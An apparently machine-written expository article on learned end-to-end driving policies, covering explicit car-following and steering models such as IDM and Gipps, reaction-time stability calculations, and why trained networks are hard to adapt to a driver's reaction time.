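# Black-box learned driving models: adapting them to a driver's reaction time and control, and assuring their safety

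## Learned driving models and the drivers who use them

A learned driving model is a neural network that turns the readings of a car's sensors into a path for the car to follow, or directly into steering, braking and acceleration. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples of driving. Engineers have long built driving software with a separate program for each part of the job, and much of that software has settings that a person can read and change, such as the gap to keep from the car in front. A trained network usually has no such settings, which makes it hard to fit to a particular driver, who may react slowly or brake roughly, and hard to show that it is safe.

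### From separate modules to one trained network

The older design is a pipeline of modules, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes five. Sensing collects images from cameras, distances from lidar (a laser scanner), the speeds of nearby objects from radar, and the car's position from satellites. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles and people in this data. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next, planning chooses a path that avoids them, and control steers, accelerates and brakes to follow that path.

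Each module passes on its result in a form that an engineer chose. A perception module might output a box around an object and the label "cyclist". If the car then brakes for no good reason, someone can inspect the outputs one at a time and find the module that went wrong. But the box and the label leave out the rest of the scene, some of which might have been useful for planning. Errors also pass from one module to the next. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that a team may tune its perception module for detection scores that are only weakly related to how well the car plans.

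An end-to-end driving policy, or "learned policy", replaces this chain with a system that engineers train as a whole. Guan and colleagues' definition requires the training to aim at the final driving action or plan. The inputs can include camera images, lidar and radar readings, the car's own speed, a map, a route command and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language. The output is sometimes a steering angle and a throttle value, but now it is more often a trajectory, a series of points for the car to pass through, which a separate controller follows.

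Learned driving models date back to at least 1989, when ALVINN, a road-following network, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32. As Kapse describes it, 29 hidden units processed these inputs, and 46 output units gave a turn somewhere between sharp left and sharp right. In 2016 PilotNet, a network from the chip company Nvidia, steered a car on real roads using images from a front camera. But at a junction the correct response to the same image can be a left turn, a right turn or neither, so researchers began to give the network a navigation command along with the image. The command determines where the car goes, but how it drives there still comes from the training.

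People usually call these systems black boxes, though the term fits some better than others. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the term only for models with many parameters that people cannot interpret, usually set by minimising an error measure over a training set. PilotNet fits that description well. UniAD, a research system from 2023, fits it less well because an engineer can inspect some of its intermediate outputs, such as the map and the tracked objects. It detects and tracks objects, maps the road, predicts motion, estimates which space is occupied and plans a path, and all these parts are trained to serve the plan. Many influential recent systems keep learned intermediate outputs of this kind.

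Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may use an intermediate task such as object detection only to train the network and then remove it, which leaves little to inspect in the car on the road except its trajectory. If the car still computes the detections while it drives, they can help with debugging and monitoring, though computing them may slow the system down. Even then, the detections may not explain the plan, because joint training can let a network rely heavily on the car's own speed and route while making little use of the camera images. A display could show a pedestrian in the right place even though that detection had almost no effect on the plan.

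A network is opaque when people cannot tell from its weights why it acts as it does or how it will act elsewhere. Opacity is different from secrecy, because even the manufacturer's own engineers, who can see every weight, have this difficulty. Interpretability methods are attempts to reduce it. For safety, being unable to predict how the network will act elsewhere is probably the more serious problem, since an engineer can accept a poor explanation of how the car handles one junction well but still needs to know what it will do at the next.

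### How training shapes a policy

Most learned policies begin with imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. The network receives the sensor data from one moment of a recording and produces an action or a path. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring this output closer to what the human did. Recordings are plentiful, so the method scales well. Its best-known weakness is drift. Competent drivers seldom stray from their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. A policy that strays slightly soon meets situations it has hardly been trained for, and its errors grow. Researchers counter this by adding artificially disturbed recordings, or by asking an expert for the right action in situations that the policy's own errors produce. Guan and colleagues also raise the subtler problem that a recording holds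 only one driver's response to a situation, when another response might have been just as safe.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward instead of recorded driving. The policy acts, preferably in a simulator, and its score might rise with progress and fall with collisions. Training then shifts the weights towards actions that score well. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, note that this often takes millions of interactions. They also warn that safety, comfort, efficiency and obedience to traffic rules must all be combined into one score, and that a policy with a higher score may not be safer on the road. They consider imitation a good way to start training a policy and reinforcement learning a good way to refine it, and hybrid systems use the two in that order.

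Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, more specific set of data or rewards. It is the obvious way to adapt a policy to one person, but it can alter weights that the rest of the policy's behaviour depends on. Xu and colleagues list catastrophic forgetting, in which new training degrades a network's earlier abilities, among the field's well-known problems. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a policy for one customer's motorway driving therefore has to ask whether its earlier roundabout tests still apply.

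### Where a human driver comes in

Whether this concerns a particular driver depends on what the car leaves the human to do. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sets out the standard scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the vehicle, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 while parking.

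At Level 2, or supervised driving, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. According to SAE International's summary chart (2021), the person must supervise constantly and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. This duty comes from the design of the system, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver and is neglecting that role. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for Level 2 systems, also leaves responsibility with the driver throughout. It acknowledges that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less closely.

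The drafters' countermeasure is driver monitoring, which uses cameras or sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive. It can detect hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, but the drafters concede that it cannot yet directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. Supervising the car is more demanding under newer UN rules. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety body, objects that these rules let the car start overtaking without the driver's confirmation and let the driver keep both hands off the wheel on motorways. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to notice the problem and take hold of the wheel before correcting the car.

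Any such resumption of control by the human is a takeover, whether the car requests it or the driver decides on it. At Level 3, the car drives without supervision under limited conditions, and the human is a fallback driver who must take over when the system requests it. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that this handover, unlike the one at Level 2, is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready. UN Regulation 157, reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, covers lane keeping at this level. It requires the car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly, and to suspend any unrelated activity on its built-in screens as soon as it requests a takeover. Drivers take longer to respond to such a request than to brake for a brake light, because they may first have to look up and work out what the traffic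 is doing.

A human driver can also enter the subject as someone to simulate. Engineers use driver models to predict what nearby cars will do, to fill a simulator with traffic, or to make an automated car drive in a way that feels familiar to its passengers. Brown and colleagues, who reviewed 200 of these models, fit them all into one loop. With *x* for the physical state of the traffic, a driver makes an observation *z* of it, and the observation changes the driver's internal state *b*, which holds goals, traits and a mental picture of the surroundings. From *b* comes an action *u*, the action moves the car, and the loop begins again:

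- observation: *z* ~ *G*(*x*)
- internal state: *b*(next) ~ *H*(*b*, *z*)
- action: *u* ~ *π*(*b*)

The sign "~" means that each result is drawn from a range of possibilities, since the same driver does not do the same thing every time. An explicit driver model implements this loop with a formula that has a few parameters, such as reaction delay, each with a stated meaning. A learned policy can implement it with weights instead. In either case, a simulated driver who brakes half a second too early will make a dangerous situation look harmless.

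A driverless taxi has no supervisor or fallback driver, and under the ISO/SAE standard its passengers are neither drivers nor fallback-ready users. Its software may well predict the behaviour of drivers in other cars, but it does not have to suit the reaction time of anyone at its own controls. The problem of assuring its safety is more acute, because no human in the car is there to catch a bad plan. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, the regulations make the same division between features that need a fallback user and features that do not.

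### What a driver can do and what a driver likes

Driver capability is how fast a person can react and how precisely they can steer and brake. Reaction time is the delay between an event that a driver could notice and the start of the driver's response. Driving style is how a person prefers to drive or be driven, including their usual speed, the gaps they leave and how readily they change lanes. Capability and style are easy to confuse, partly because research on driver models often handles them under one heading. Brown and colleagues, for instance, name skills, preferences and style separately, but then group all of them, along with fatigue and distraction, as "traits" for a model to estimate.

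A hypothetical driver reacts slowly and prefers short gaps. She drives at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 24 metres behind the car in front, and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. Her time headway, the gap divided by her speed, is 0.8 seconds. If the car in front brakes hard to a standstill, she travels 45 metres before she starts braking. If both cars brake at the same rate, she needs a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid a collision. In this simple case, her headway must be at least as long as her reaction time, but it is only slightly more than half as long.

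A Level 2 car that copied her style would keep the 0.8-second gap, and she would probably be pleased with it. The short gap may be safe as long as the system brakes promptly, but it stops being safe when the system fails to detect the car in front and she has to brake instead. A car fitted to her capability would leave more room where she might have to take over, and she might well find that irritating.

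This raises two questions. Can anyone adjust a learned policy to how fast a particular driver reacts and how precisely they control the car, not only to their preferences? And what evidence could show that an opaque policy is safe, both as the manufacturer first tested it and after any adjustment?

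## How explicit driver models represent reaction time and control

If an explicit driver model has a parameter for delay, an engineer can raise it to simulate a driver who reacts more slowly. One of the standard formulas has no such parameter, and adding one changes how the other parameters have to be set.

### A formula for following another car

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car in front, and the speed Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. With *D* for the gap that the driver wants at that moment, the usual form is:

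- acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*D*/*s*)²]
- *D* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

The formula has five adjustable parameters. The values below come from Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₀ | speed the driver wants on an empty road | 128 km/h |
| *T* | time headway the driver wants when following | 1.1 s |
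| *s*₀ | gap the driver leaves in standing traffic | 2 m |
| *a* | acceleration when pulling away on a clear road | 1 m/s² |
| *b* | braking the driver finds comfortable | 1.5 m/s² |

The first two terms in the bracket make the car accelerate on an empty road, and the acceleration shrinks as the car nears *v*₀. The last term makes it brake, and grows quickly once the actual gap is shorter than the wanted one. At 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at the same speed, the wanted gap is 2 + 33 = 35 metres. If the driver is closing at 5 metres per second, the final part of *D* adds another 61 metres. At an actual gap of 96 metres, the bracket comes to about −0.5, so the car is already braking gently.

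In an emergency, the IDM brakes harder than it needs to. If a car must slow at 3 m/s² to stop short of an obstacle, twice the comfortable rate, the IDM brakes at roughly 3²/1.5 = 6 m/s² until the situation is back under control. Its developers call the model collision-free for this reason. But the formula does not limit braking. If the car needed to slow at 5 m/s², the formula would give about 17 m/s², which an ordinary car cannot achieve.

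All five IDM parameters describe what a driver prefers. Even the acceleration *a* reflects habit rather than the car's limit. The original work's 0.73 m/s² corresponds to reaching 100 km/h in 45 seconds, while an average car can do it in 10 to 20. *T* is the easiest parameter to misread. It is a desired time gap, and a simulated driver with *T* = 1.1 seconds still responds to the car in front without delay. Treiber and colleagues object that modellers sometimes set reaction time equal to *T*, although headway belongs to driving style and reaction time is essentially physiological, so the two are at most weakly correlated. The IDM can represent a driver's preference for a 0.8-second headway, but it has no parameter for the 1.5 seconds she needs to start braking.

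### Where reaction time enters

Modellers usually give a driver a reaction time τ by computing the acceleration at time *t* from the speed, gap and closing speed at time *t* − τ. A simulation can also add an unintended delay because it updates its cars in time steps. In the work on delays, a step of 2 seconds had about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 second.

Gipps's 1981 model included a response time from the start, and it is the only one of the five car-following models compared in *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) that has one. At each step the driver takes the lower of two speeds, one suited to an empty road and one that would still be safe if the car in front began to brake. *Resolving Collisions for the Gipps Car-Following Model* (2019) explains that the safe speed must let the follower stop behind the leader when the leader brakes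 at an assumed rate. The follower takes a time τ to adopt a new speed, holds that speed for a further margin, which Gipps mostly set at τ/2, and only then brakes.

Solving this condition for speed gives the formula that *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) prints in full:

- safe speed = −*b*τ + √(*b*²τ² + *b*[2*s* − *v*τ + *v*ₗ²/*B*])

Here *b* is the follower's braking rate, *v*ₗ the leader's speed, *B* the follower's guess at the leader's braking rate, and *s* the gap beyond the distance the driver keeps at a standstill. If both cars travel at the same steady speed and *B* equals *b*, the equation reduces to *s* = 1.5τ*v*, so the gap grows in proportion to reaction time. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) gives Gipps's original constants as two-thirds of a second for the reaction and 1 second for reaction and margin together.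 The protection this gap gives depends on *B*, because a leader who brakes harder than *B* stops in less distance than the follower allowed for.

### Two drivers at 30 metres per second

Suppose two drivers each follow another car at 30 metres per second, one with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and the other with 1.8 seconds. If all the cars brake equally hard, each gap must cover the distance the driver travels before starting to brake, which is 24 metres for the quicker driver and 54 metres for the slower one. Gipps's model adds a safety margin of half the reaction time, which would raise these gaps to 36 and 81 metres.

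A longer gap is only part of the adjustment, because delay also affects how well a driver corrects small changes of speed. Many early following models make the acceleration depend on a delayed speed difference, and the simplest version is:

- acceleration at time *t* = *k* × (leader's speed − own speed), both at time *t* − τ

The gain *k* is how strongly the driver responds to a speed difference from the car ahead. With *k* = 0.5 per second, a difference of 2 m/s produces an acceleration of 1 m/s², one reaction time later. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) describes how this delay makes the follower keep braking after the speed difference has closed, drop below the leader's speed, and then accelerate for too long.

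Whether such swings die out along a line of identical cars is a short calculation. Let the first car's speed rise and fall in a regular wave of angular frequency ω. Each follower passes the wave on with its size multiplied by

- *k* / √(*k*² + ω² − 2*k*ω sin(ωτ))

The wave shrinks if this factor is below 1, which requires 2*k* sin(ωτ) to be smaller than ω. Since sin(ωτ) is always less than ωτ, every wave shrinks as long as *k*τ is no more than 0.5. When *k*τ is above 0.5, slow waves grow. *Investigating the Relationship between Freeway Rear-end Crash Rates and Macroscopically Modelled Reaction* (2020) cites the same limit from a 1965 work by May.

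*k*τ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the quicker driver and 0.9 for the slower one. If the lead car's speed rises and falls by 1 metre per second in a cycle of about 12.6 seconds, each driver in a line of quick drivers multiplies that variation by 0.90, so it shrinks to 0.6 metres per second by the fifth follower. In a line of slow drivers, each multiplies it by 1.52, and the fifth follower's speed varies by 8 metres per second in each direction.

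The slower driver therefore needs a lower gain as well as a longer delay. At *k* = 0.25 per second, *k*τ is 0.45 and the waves die out again. But the lower gain is another reason the driver needs a longer gap. When the leader slows permanently, the gap in this model shrinks by the drop in speed divided by *k*. For a drop of 5 metres per second, that is 10 metres at the old gain and 20 at the new one. An engineer modelling the slower driver therefore has to change the delay, gain and gap together.

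The critical delay depends on the whole model and is not a constant of human driving. It is about 0.7 seconds in *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025) and falls as more cars share the road. It is 0.8 seconds in Treiber and colleagues' simulation of 100 cars using a delayed IDM, where each driver watches only the car ahead. These figures look too low for real traffic. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019), for instance, assumes an average reaction time of 1.2 seconds.

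Anticipation probably explains much of the difference. Treiber and colleagues simulated drivers who responded to five cars ahead, and the line of cars stayed stable with reaction times of up to 1.3 seconds. Crashes began only when reaction times exceeded 1.8 seconds, which is longer than the drivers' 1.68-second headway. The simulated drivers also estimated how much the gap would shrink before they responded. A reaction time measured in a laboratory could therefore understate how well an experienced driver copes, and a quick driver who watches only the car directly ahead might do worse than a slower one who watches several.

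The same model also includes perception errors, which are part of a driver's capability too. Simulated drivers misjudge distances by about 5 per cent, and the errors persist, since a driver who underestimates a gap now will probably still underestimate it a second later. All these additions increase the IDM's parameters from five to ten.

### Steering and perceived risk

None of these formulas covers steering. A simple steering rule turns the wheel in proportion to the difference between the road's direction a fixed time ahead and the direction the car will be pointing by then. Its two settings are the preview time and the gain. *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (Jensen, Luster and colleagues, 2022) describes Salvucci and Gray's steering model as relying on drivers' tendency to look at a near point and a far point. The far point helps the driver anticipate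 a bend, and the near point helps the driver correct the car's position in the lane.

The Driver's Risk Field covers both steering and speed. Jensen and colleagues trace it to simulator experiments by Kolekar and colleagues, who put obstacles at various positions in front of a car and recorded how people responded. The field is a zone ahead of the car that represents the driver's belief about where the car might be in the next few seconds. It is highest near the car and fades with distance, and six parameters set its shape:

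- *p* sets how steeply the height of the field changes with distance.
- *t*ₗₐ is the look-ahead time, so the field reaches further at higher speed.
- *c* is the width of the field at the car itself, fixed at a quarter of the car's width.
- *m* is how fast the field widens with distance when the car is going straight.
- *k*₁ and *k*₂ are how much the inner and outer sides of the field widen as the driver turns the wheel.

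The last two reflect the motor control finding that people's steering varies more the further they turn the wheel. When *k*₁ is smaller than *k*₂, the simulated driver cuts corners, as people do.

A separate map assigns a cost to every place in the scene, with 0 for the driver's own lane and 500 for the ground beyond the road's edge. The perceived risk is the sum, over all points, of the field multiplied by the cost. If this risk is below the simulated driver's personal threshold, the driver speeds up towards a desired speed and uses the simple steering rule. If it is above the threshold and the driver is still below the desired speed, the driver looks for a steering angle that would bring the risk back down to the threshold, and slows only if no angle is enough. The driver does not keep strictly to the centre of the lane, because any position with tolerable risk is acceptable.

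The developers fitted the model to one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times with instructions to drive faster. They estimated the field from the normal runs and kept it for the fast ones, changing only the threshold, the desired speed and the settings that turn risk into action. This is close to separating capability from style, since the same person drove under different instructions. But the developers assumed this separation, and data from one volunteer cannot show that the field would change in the right way for someone with poorer control. The model also has no reaction delay among its six parameters. The look-ahead time is how far into the future the driver thinks, not how late the driver responds.

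Jensen and colleagues fitted a related model to six engineering students. The simulated car goes along a night-time road with four tyres lying in it, and the model gives each possible combination of acceleration and turning rate a probability:

- probability of an action ∝ exp(−risk of the position it leads to − effort of the action)

Five weights in the model determine how much a driver minds leaving the centre line, approaching an obstacle, missing the target speed, accelerating and turning. A standard optimisation method is guaranteed to find the best weights for each driver. The fitted model predicted positions 20 seconds ahead to within a few metres. It was less accurate at predicting when drivers sped up or slowed down, and it considered only accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s², so it could not represent an emergency stop.

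### Estimating the settings for one person

Fitting a formula to a large set of recordings usually produces a model of an average driver. Brown and colleagues call choosing parameter values to suit a particular driver "trait estimation". This is easier when the formula has few parameters, because a car may observe another driver for only a few seconds.

*Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues, 2020) fits the IDM to an individual driver using a particle filter, which tracks many guesses at once. Each guess, or particle, combines a desired speed with an amount of randomness in the driver's acceleration. The filter uses each guess to predict the car's next position, then weights the guess by how close the prediction was to the real position. It copies guesses with high weights, while those with low weights tend to disappear,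 and it adds a little noise to avoid settling too early. After some seconds, the remaining guesses cluster around values that suit the driver.

They tested the result on 15 scenes from an American motorway and 15 from German ones, each with 20 cars over 5 seconds. On the American data, the IDM's typical position error at the end was 5.9 metres, against 10.4 for a neural network trained to imitate drivers, and the network's cars collided while the IDM's did not. But assuming that every car keeps its speed gave an error of 6.2 metres on the American data, and only 2.4 metres on the German data, against 8.0 for the IDM. The filter also needed 30 seconds of computing for a 5-second scene.

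The larger limitation for fitting a car to a person is that the filter left *T* and the standstill gap at default values, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect is why it did badly in Germany. It also couldn't estimate reaction time, because the formula didn't include one. Adding one might not be enough. If anticipation can make up for delay, as in Treiber and colleagues' simulations, then a slow driver who plans ahead and a quick one who does not could produce similar data in ordinary traffic. Telling them apart would probably require sudden events that neither could foresee, which are rare in a few seconds of normal driving.

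### Planning for a driver nobody has measured

A controller can also allow for a range of driver behaviour instead of relying on an exact estimate. *A Stochastic Model Predictive Control Approach for Driver-Aided Intersection Crossing* (Katriniok, Kojchev and colleagues, 2019) considers human drivers who cross a junction without traffic lights while their cars advise them on speed. In the model, each driver responds after a delay, with an acceleration equal to the difference between advised and actual speed multiplied by a gain. The controller assumes only that the gain is between 0.5 and 1.2 per second, the delay is between 0 and 2 seconds, and the driver's error in following the advice is at most 1 metre per second either way.

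Every quarter of a second, the controller draws 99 random drivers from these ranges and searches for advice that would keep the car within its limits and clear of the others for all 99 over the next 10 seconds. By a known result for this method, the chance that the real driver breaks the limits on speed and acceleration at the next step is at most 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Long delays cause problems here too, because a driver with a strong gain can swing more and more widely around the advised speed. The researchers therefore added a correction based on the car's current speed to reduce the swings.

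In a simulated crossing with four cars, this controller avoided every collision. When a version used a single guess for each driver's delay, two pairs of cars collided, although the guesses were wrong by only 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. The controller was tested at only one simulated junction and did not yet run in real time. The 1 per cent figure also depends on the assumed ranges, so it does not apply to a driver who needs 2.5 seconds, which is outside them. Katriniok and colleagues concede that realistic values for a typical driver are hard to determine.

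### What the formulas leave out

Because the models have so few settings, they miss much of what drivers do. The IDM and its delayed version represent driving in only a single lane. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing reproduced the general patterns of real jams with identical drivers, but they say that closer agreement would require different types of driver. The filter treats a person's settings as constant during observation, although fatigue or a phone call can change a reaction time within one journey.

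The Driver's Risk Field matched published trends in seven kinds of situation, from bends to oncoming traffic. However, after overtaking a car, its simulated driver does not fully return to its own lane. The simulated driver would also speed up at a junction, because a junction has more open road and the field represents danger only from physical objects. The developers suggest adding an artificial penalty for junctions, traffic lights and crossings, but this requires someone to anticipate each case.

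Explicit models remain useful where people need a stated delay that they can check, as in the reference drivers that regulators write into their rules. Jensen and colleagues concede that networks trained on recorded driving have proved more versatile than their own model across the full variety of traffic, though these networks are harder to interpret and need far more data. Some researchers combine a formula with a network to get some of the advantages of each.

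## Why a trained driving network has no reaction-time setting

An engineer can make a delayed IDM represent a slower-reacting driver by changing one number and then retuning a few others. A learned policy has no such number, even though its training recordings almost certainly include people who react slowly. There are several largely independent reasons for this, so removing one leaves the rest.

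### One policy from many drivers

Imitation learning usually pools recordings from many people without telling the network who was driving. Where two people respond differently to the same scene, no single output can match both. A common training rule penalises the squared difference between the network's output and the recorded action, and the output with the smallest total penalty is then the mean:

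- best output for scene *z* = average of the actions recorded in scene *z*

Suppose half the recordings come from drivers who react in 0.8 seconds and half from drivers who react in 1.8 seconds, and all then brake at 6 m/s². After the car in front brakes, the average response is no braking for 0.8 seconds, 3 m/s² for the next second, and 6 m/s² from then on, which matches no driver in the data. With hundreds of different reaction times, the steps merge into a gradual increase, leaving no delay that an engineer could lengthen.

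Guan and colleagues make a similar objection about whole paths. At a turn across oncoming traffic, a driver may wait, creep forward or go, and a policy trained to match the recorded path can produce a path somewhere between these options. Some newer planners avoid this by assigning probabilities to several paths. But those probabilities reflect the mix of drivers in the data, so the car might plan like a quick driver at one moment and like a slow one at the next.

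Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases* that an IDM fitted to a whole population also describes an average driver. But an engineer can still change its headway afterwards, because headway is a separate parameter.

### Several explanations for one gap

Labelling each recording with the driver's name would reduce the averaging, but it would not show why that person drives as they do. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second might follow 54 metres behind the car in front, a headway of 1.8 seconds. She may need all of that time to react, she may react in 0.8 seconds and like to keep a second in reserve, or the road may be so empty that she has no reason to get closer. In steady traffic, all three cases produce the same recording, so a network that reproduces the gap scores equally well whichever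 is true. The recordings differ only when the car in front brakes hard.

Statisticians call parameters unidentifiable when different values fit the data equally well. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) had this problem with a model that separates what a driver wants from what the driver expects. Their fitting method could not distinguish a driver who wants a short gap from one who expects the gap to grow back to a comfortable length. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because both explanations would fit those too. They therefore favoured settings under which the simulated driver's expectations matched the recorded traffic. This rules out some absurd combinations of wants and expectations, but it cannot show which of the remaining ones is correct.

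According to *CausalDrive* (2026), planners generally train on the human's complete path, without separate targets for what the driver intended and how the driver likes to drive. *CausalDrive* splits the path into a nominal intention and a remainder that represents style. A late response to a brake light would presumably end up in that remainder along with a preference for long gaps, so the split does not isolate the driver's capability.

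### Reaction time spread over many weights

The number of weights alone makes it hard to find a reaction time in a trained network. Wei and colleagues' version of the IDM has six fitted numbers, including one for randomness. The two small networks they compared it with have 4,125 and 6,465, even though those networks only choose an acceleration from three measurements. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) had already noted, in *Development and Evaluation of Two Learning-Based Personalized Driver Models for Car-Following Behaviors*, that the parameters of learned driver models are hard to interpret physically.

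Training also does little to make a network represent the driver's delay as a separate quantity. Before a slow-reacting driver responds, the camera images show the brake lights of the car ahead, and the recording shows no braking. A second later, the brake lights are still on but the car looks larger, and the recording shows hard braking. A network can fit both moments by responding to the car's apparent size or how fast it is growing, without measuring elapsed time. The weights that do this probably also help it judge distances when it merges or approaches a queue. If so, adjusting them to delay braking would also change those manoeuvres.

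This account is an inference from how training works, and the best evidence for it is indirect. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for repeated updates to learned planners, trained two planners on one group of traffic scenarios after another. It scored them in closed-loop tests, where a planner's actions change what it meets next. The updates lowered scores on groups that the planner had not yet trained on. Even after training on a group, the planner's score on that group was still below the original level in 21 of 24 runs in one simulation mode and in all 24 in the other.

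Over 12 runs in the first mode, one of the two planners, PlanTF, failed 146 test targets after the updates that it had passed before, and passed 56 that it had failed. In half of PlanTF's runs, comparison with recorded paths showed no harm to untrained groups, so a team relying on that comparison could have missed the damage. None of these updates concerned reaction time, but they show that a change aimed at one kind of driving can widely affect others.

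### Continuing the car's recent motion

A driver who is braking now is usually still braking a tenth of a second later. A network that receives the car's recent motion can therefore predict most recorded actions by repeating the last one, while barely using the road ahead.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the recorded braking very well from this light. On the road it fails, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. The error is called causal confusion: the network treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause.

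They reproduced it by adding the previous action to the inputs of networks that played simple games. In Pong, this improved predictions on unseen recordings but lowered the score when the network played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a policy that received the car's past positions matched human recordings better than one that did not. When driving, it averaged 6.49 collisions and 2.94 interventions, compared with 3.38 and 1.30 for the other policy, though the collision figures varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version of this failure in which a policy repeats the previous action. In its review of earlier driving research, *MOON* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes a related failure called inertia, in which a policy that receives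 its own speed learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped.

The problem persists in newer systems. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) fed a false speed of zero to VAD, a widely used learned policy. Its average distance from the human path rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, and its success rate in a closed-loop test fell from 16.9 to 3.5 per cent. They then built a planner with one branch that interprets the scene without the car's speed and another that uses it. With the same false reading, this planner's average distance from the human path still rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, and its success rate fell from 19.2 to 5.8 per cent.

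Some of that error is to be expected, since any planner needs the car's speed to work out where it will be in three seconds. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a driving model that also writes out its reasoning. Over 120 clips of real driving, removing the car's motion history shifted the planned progress along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In another 120 clips, with roadworks, crowds of pedestrians and oddly behaving vehicles, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras mattered considerably more for steering.

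*DriveMA* (2026) shows three cases in which the car is stopped at a green light and an existing planner, RAP, tends to stay put. DriveMA's own planner, which chooses a broad action such as "accelerate" before it draws a path, sets off in all three. These selected cases show that inertia still happens, but not how often. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* that a model's dependence on images varies with the evaluation method, so the ratio of ten should not be taken as a general constant.

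Engineers have tried to discourage the shortcut by randomly withholding past motion during training, which *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) traces to the earlier driving network ChauffeurNet. Others have added reasoning in words. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five models that combine images and language to explain what would have prevented an accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. In one model, correct decisions to stop rose from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent, while correct decisions to keep going fell from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent. Across the study, hiding the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, so the caution they had gained from training was not tied to the danger in the scene.

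The shortcut is dangerous, and it also makes it harder for an engineer to set a reaction time. A policy that tends to continue its recent motion will respond late to a sudden obstacle, as a slow driver would, but the delay depends on what the car was doing beforehand and doesn't correspond to any driver's ability.

### No input about the person at the wheel

A learned policy's plan depends on its inputs, and those Guan and colleagues list are all about the car, the road, the route or an instruction. If no input describes the driver, the policy produces the same plan for the same scene, whether the driver reacts quickly or slowly. An input for reaction time is easy to add, but the network would learn to ignore it unless the training recordings included measured reaction times and showed how driving should vary with them.

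Supplying the missing information in words, such as a sentence about the driver's slow reactions, might have little effect. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted written reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into two driving models' reasoning about the same scene. The models planned nearly identical paths whenever they had images or motion history.

Wang and colleagues instead fitted a separate model to each driver, using 5,294 stretches of car-following by 76 people. This solves the averaging problem but doesn't produce a reaction time, because each model stores only a statistical relation between traffic and acceleration. For one driver, the better of their two methods could predict acceleration with an average error below 0.1 m/s². But it predicted only a tenth of a second ahead and was given the driver's earlier accelerations, so some of this accuracy may come from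 copying them, which is the copycat problem.

### Too few emergencies in the data

Differences in reaction time don't show in calm traffic, so a network can learn them only from sudden events. If a ten-hour recording contains one such event and the driver takes one second to react, that second is one part in 36,000 of the recording, and getting it wrong barely raises the network's average error. Real datasets are similarly unbalanced even for ordinary manoeuvres. According to Tang and colleagues, about 75 per cent of nuScenes, a standard dataset, is simple straight driving. Wei and colleagues selected 1,254 stretches of motorway driving, about five hours in all, and used about 70 per cent of them for training, but the recordings contained no crashes.

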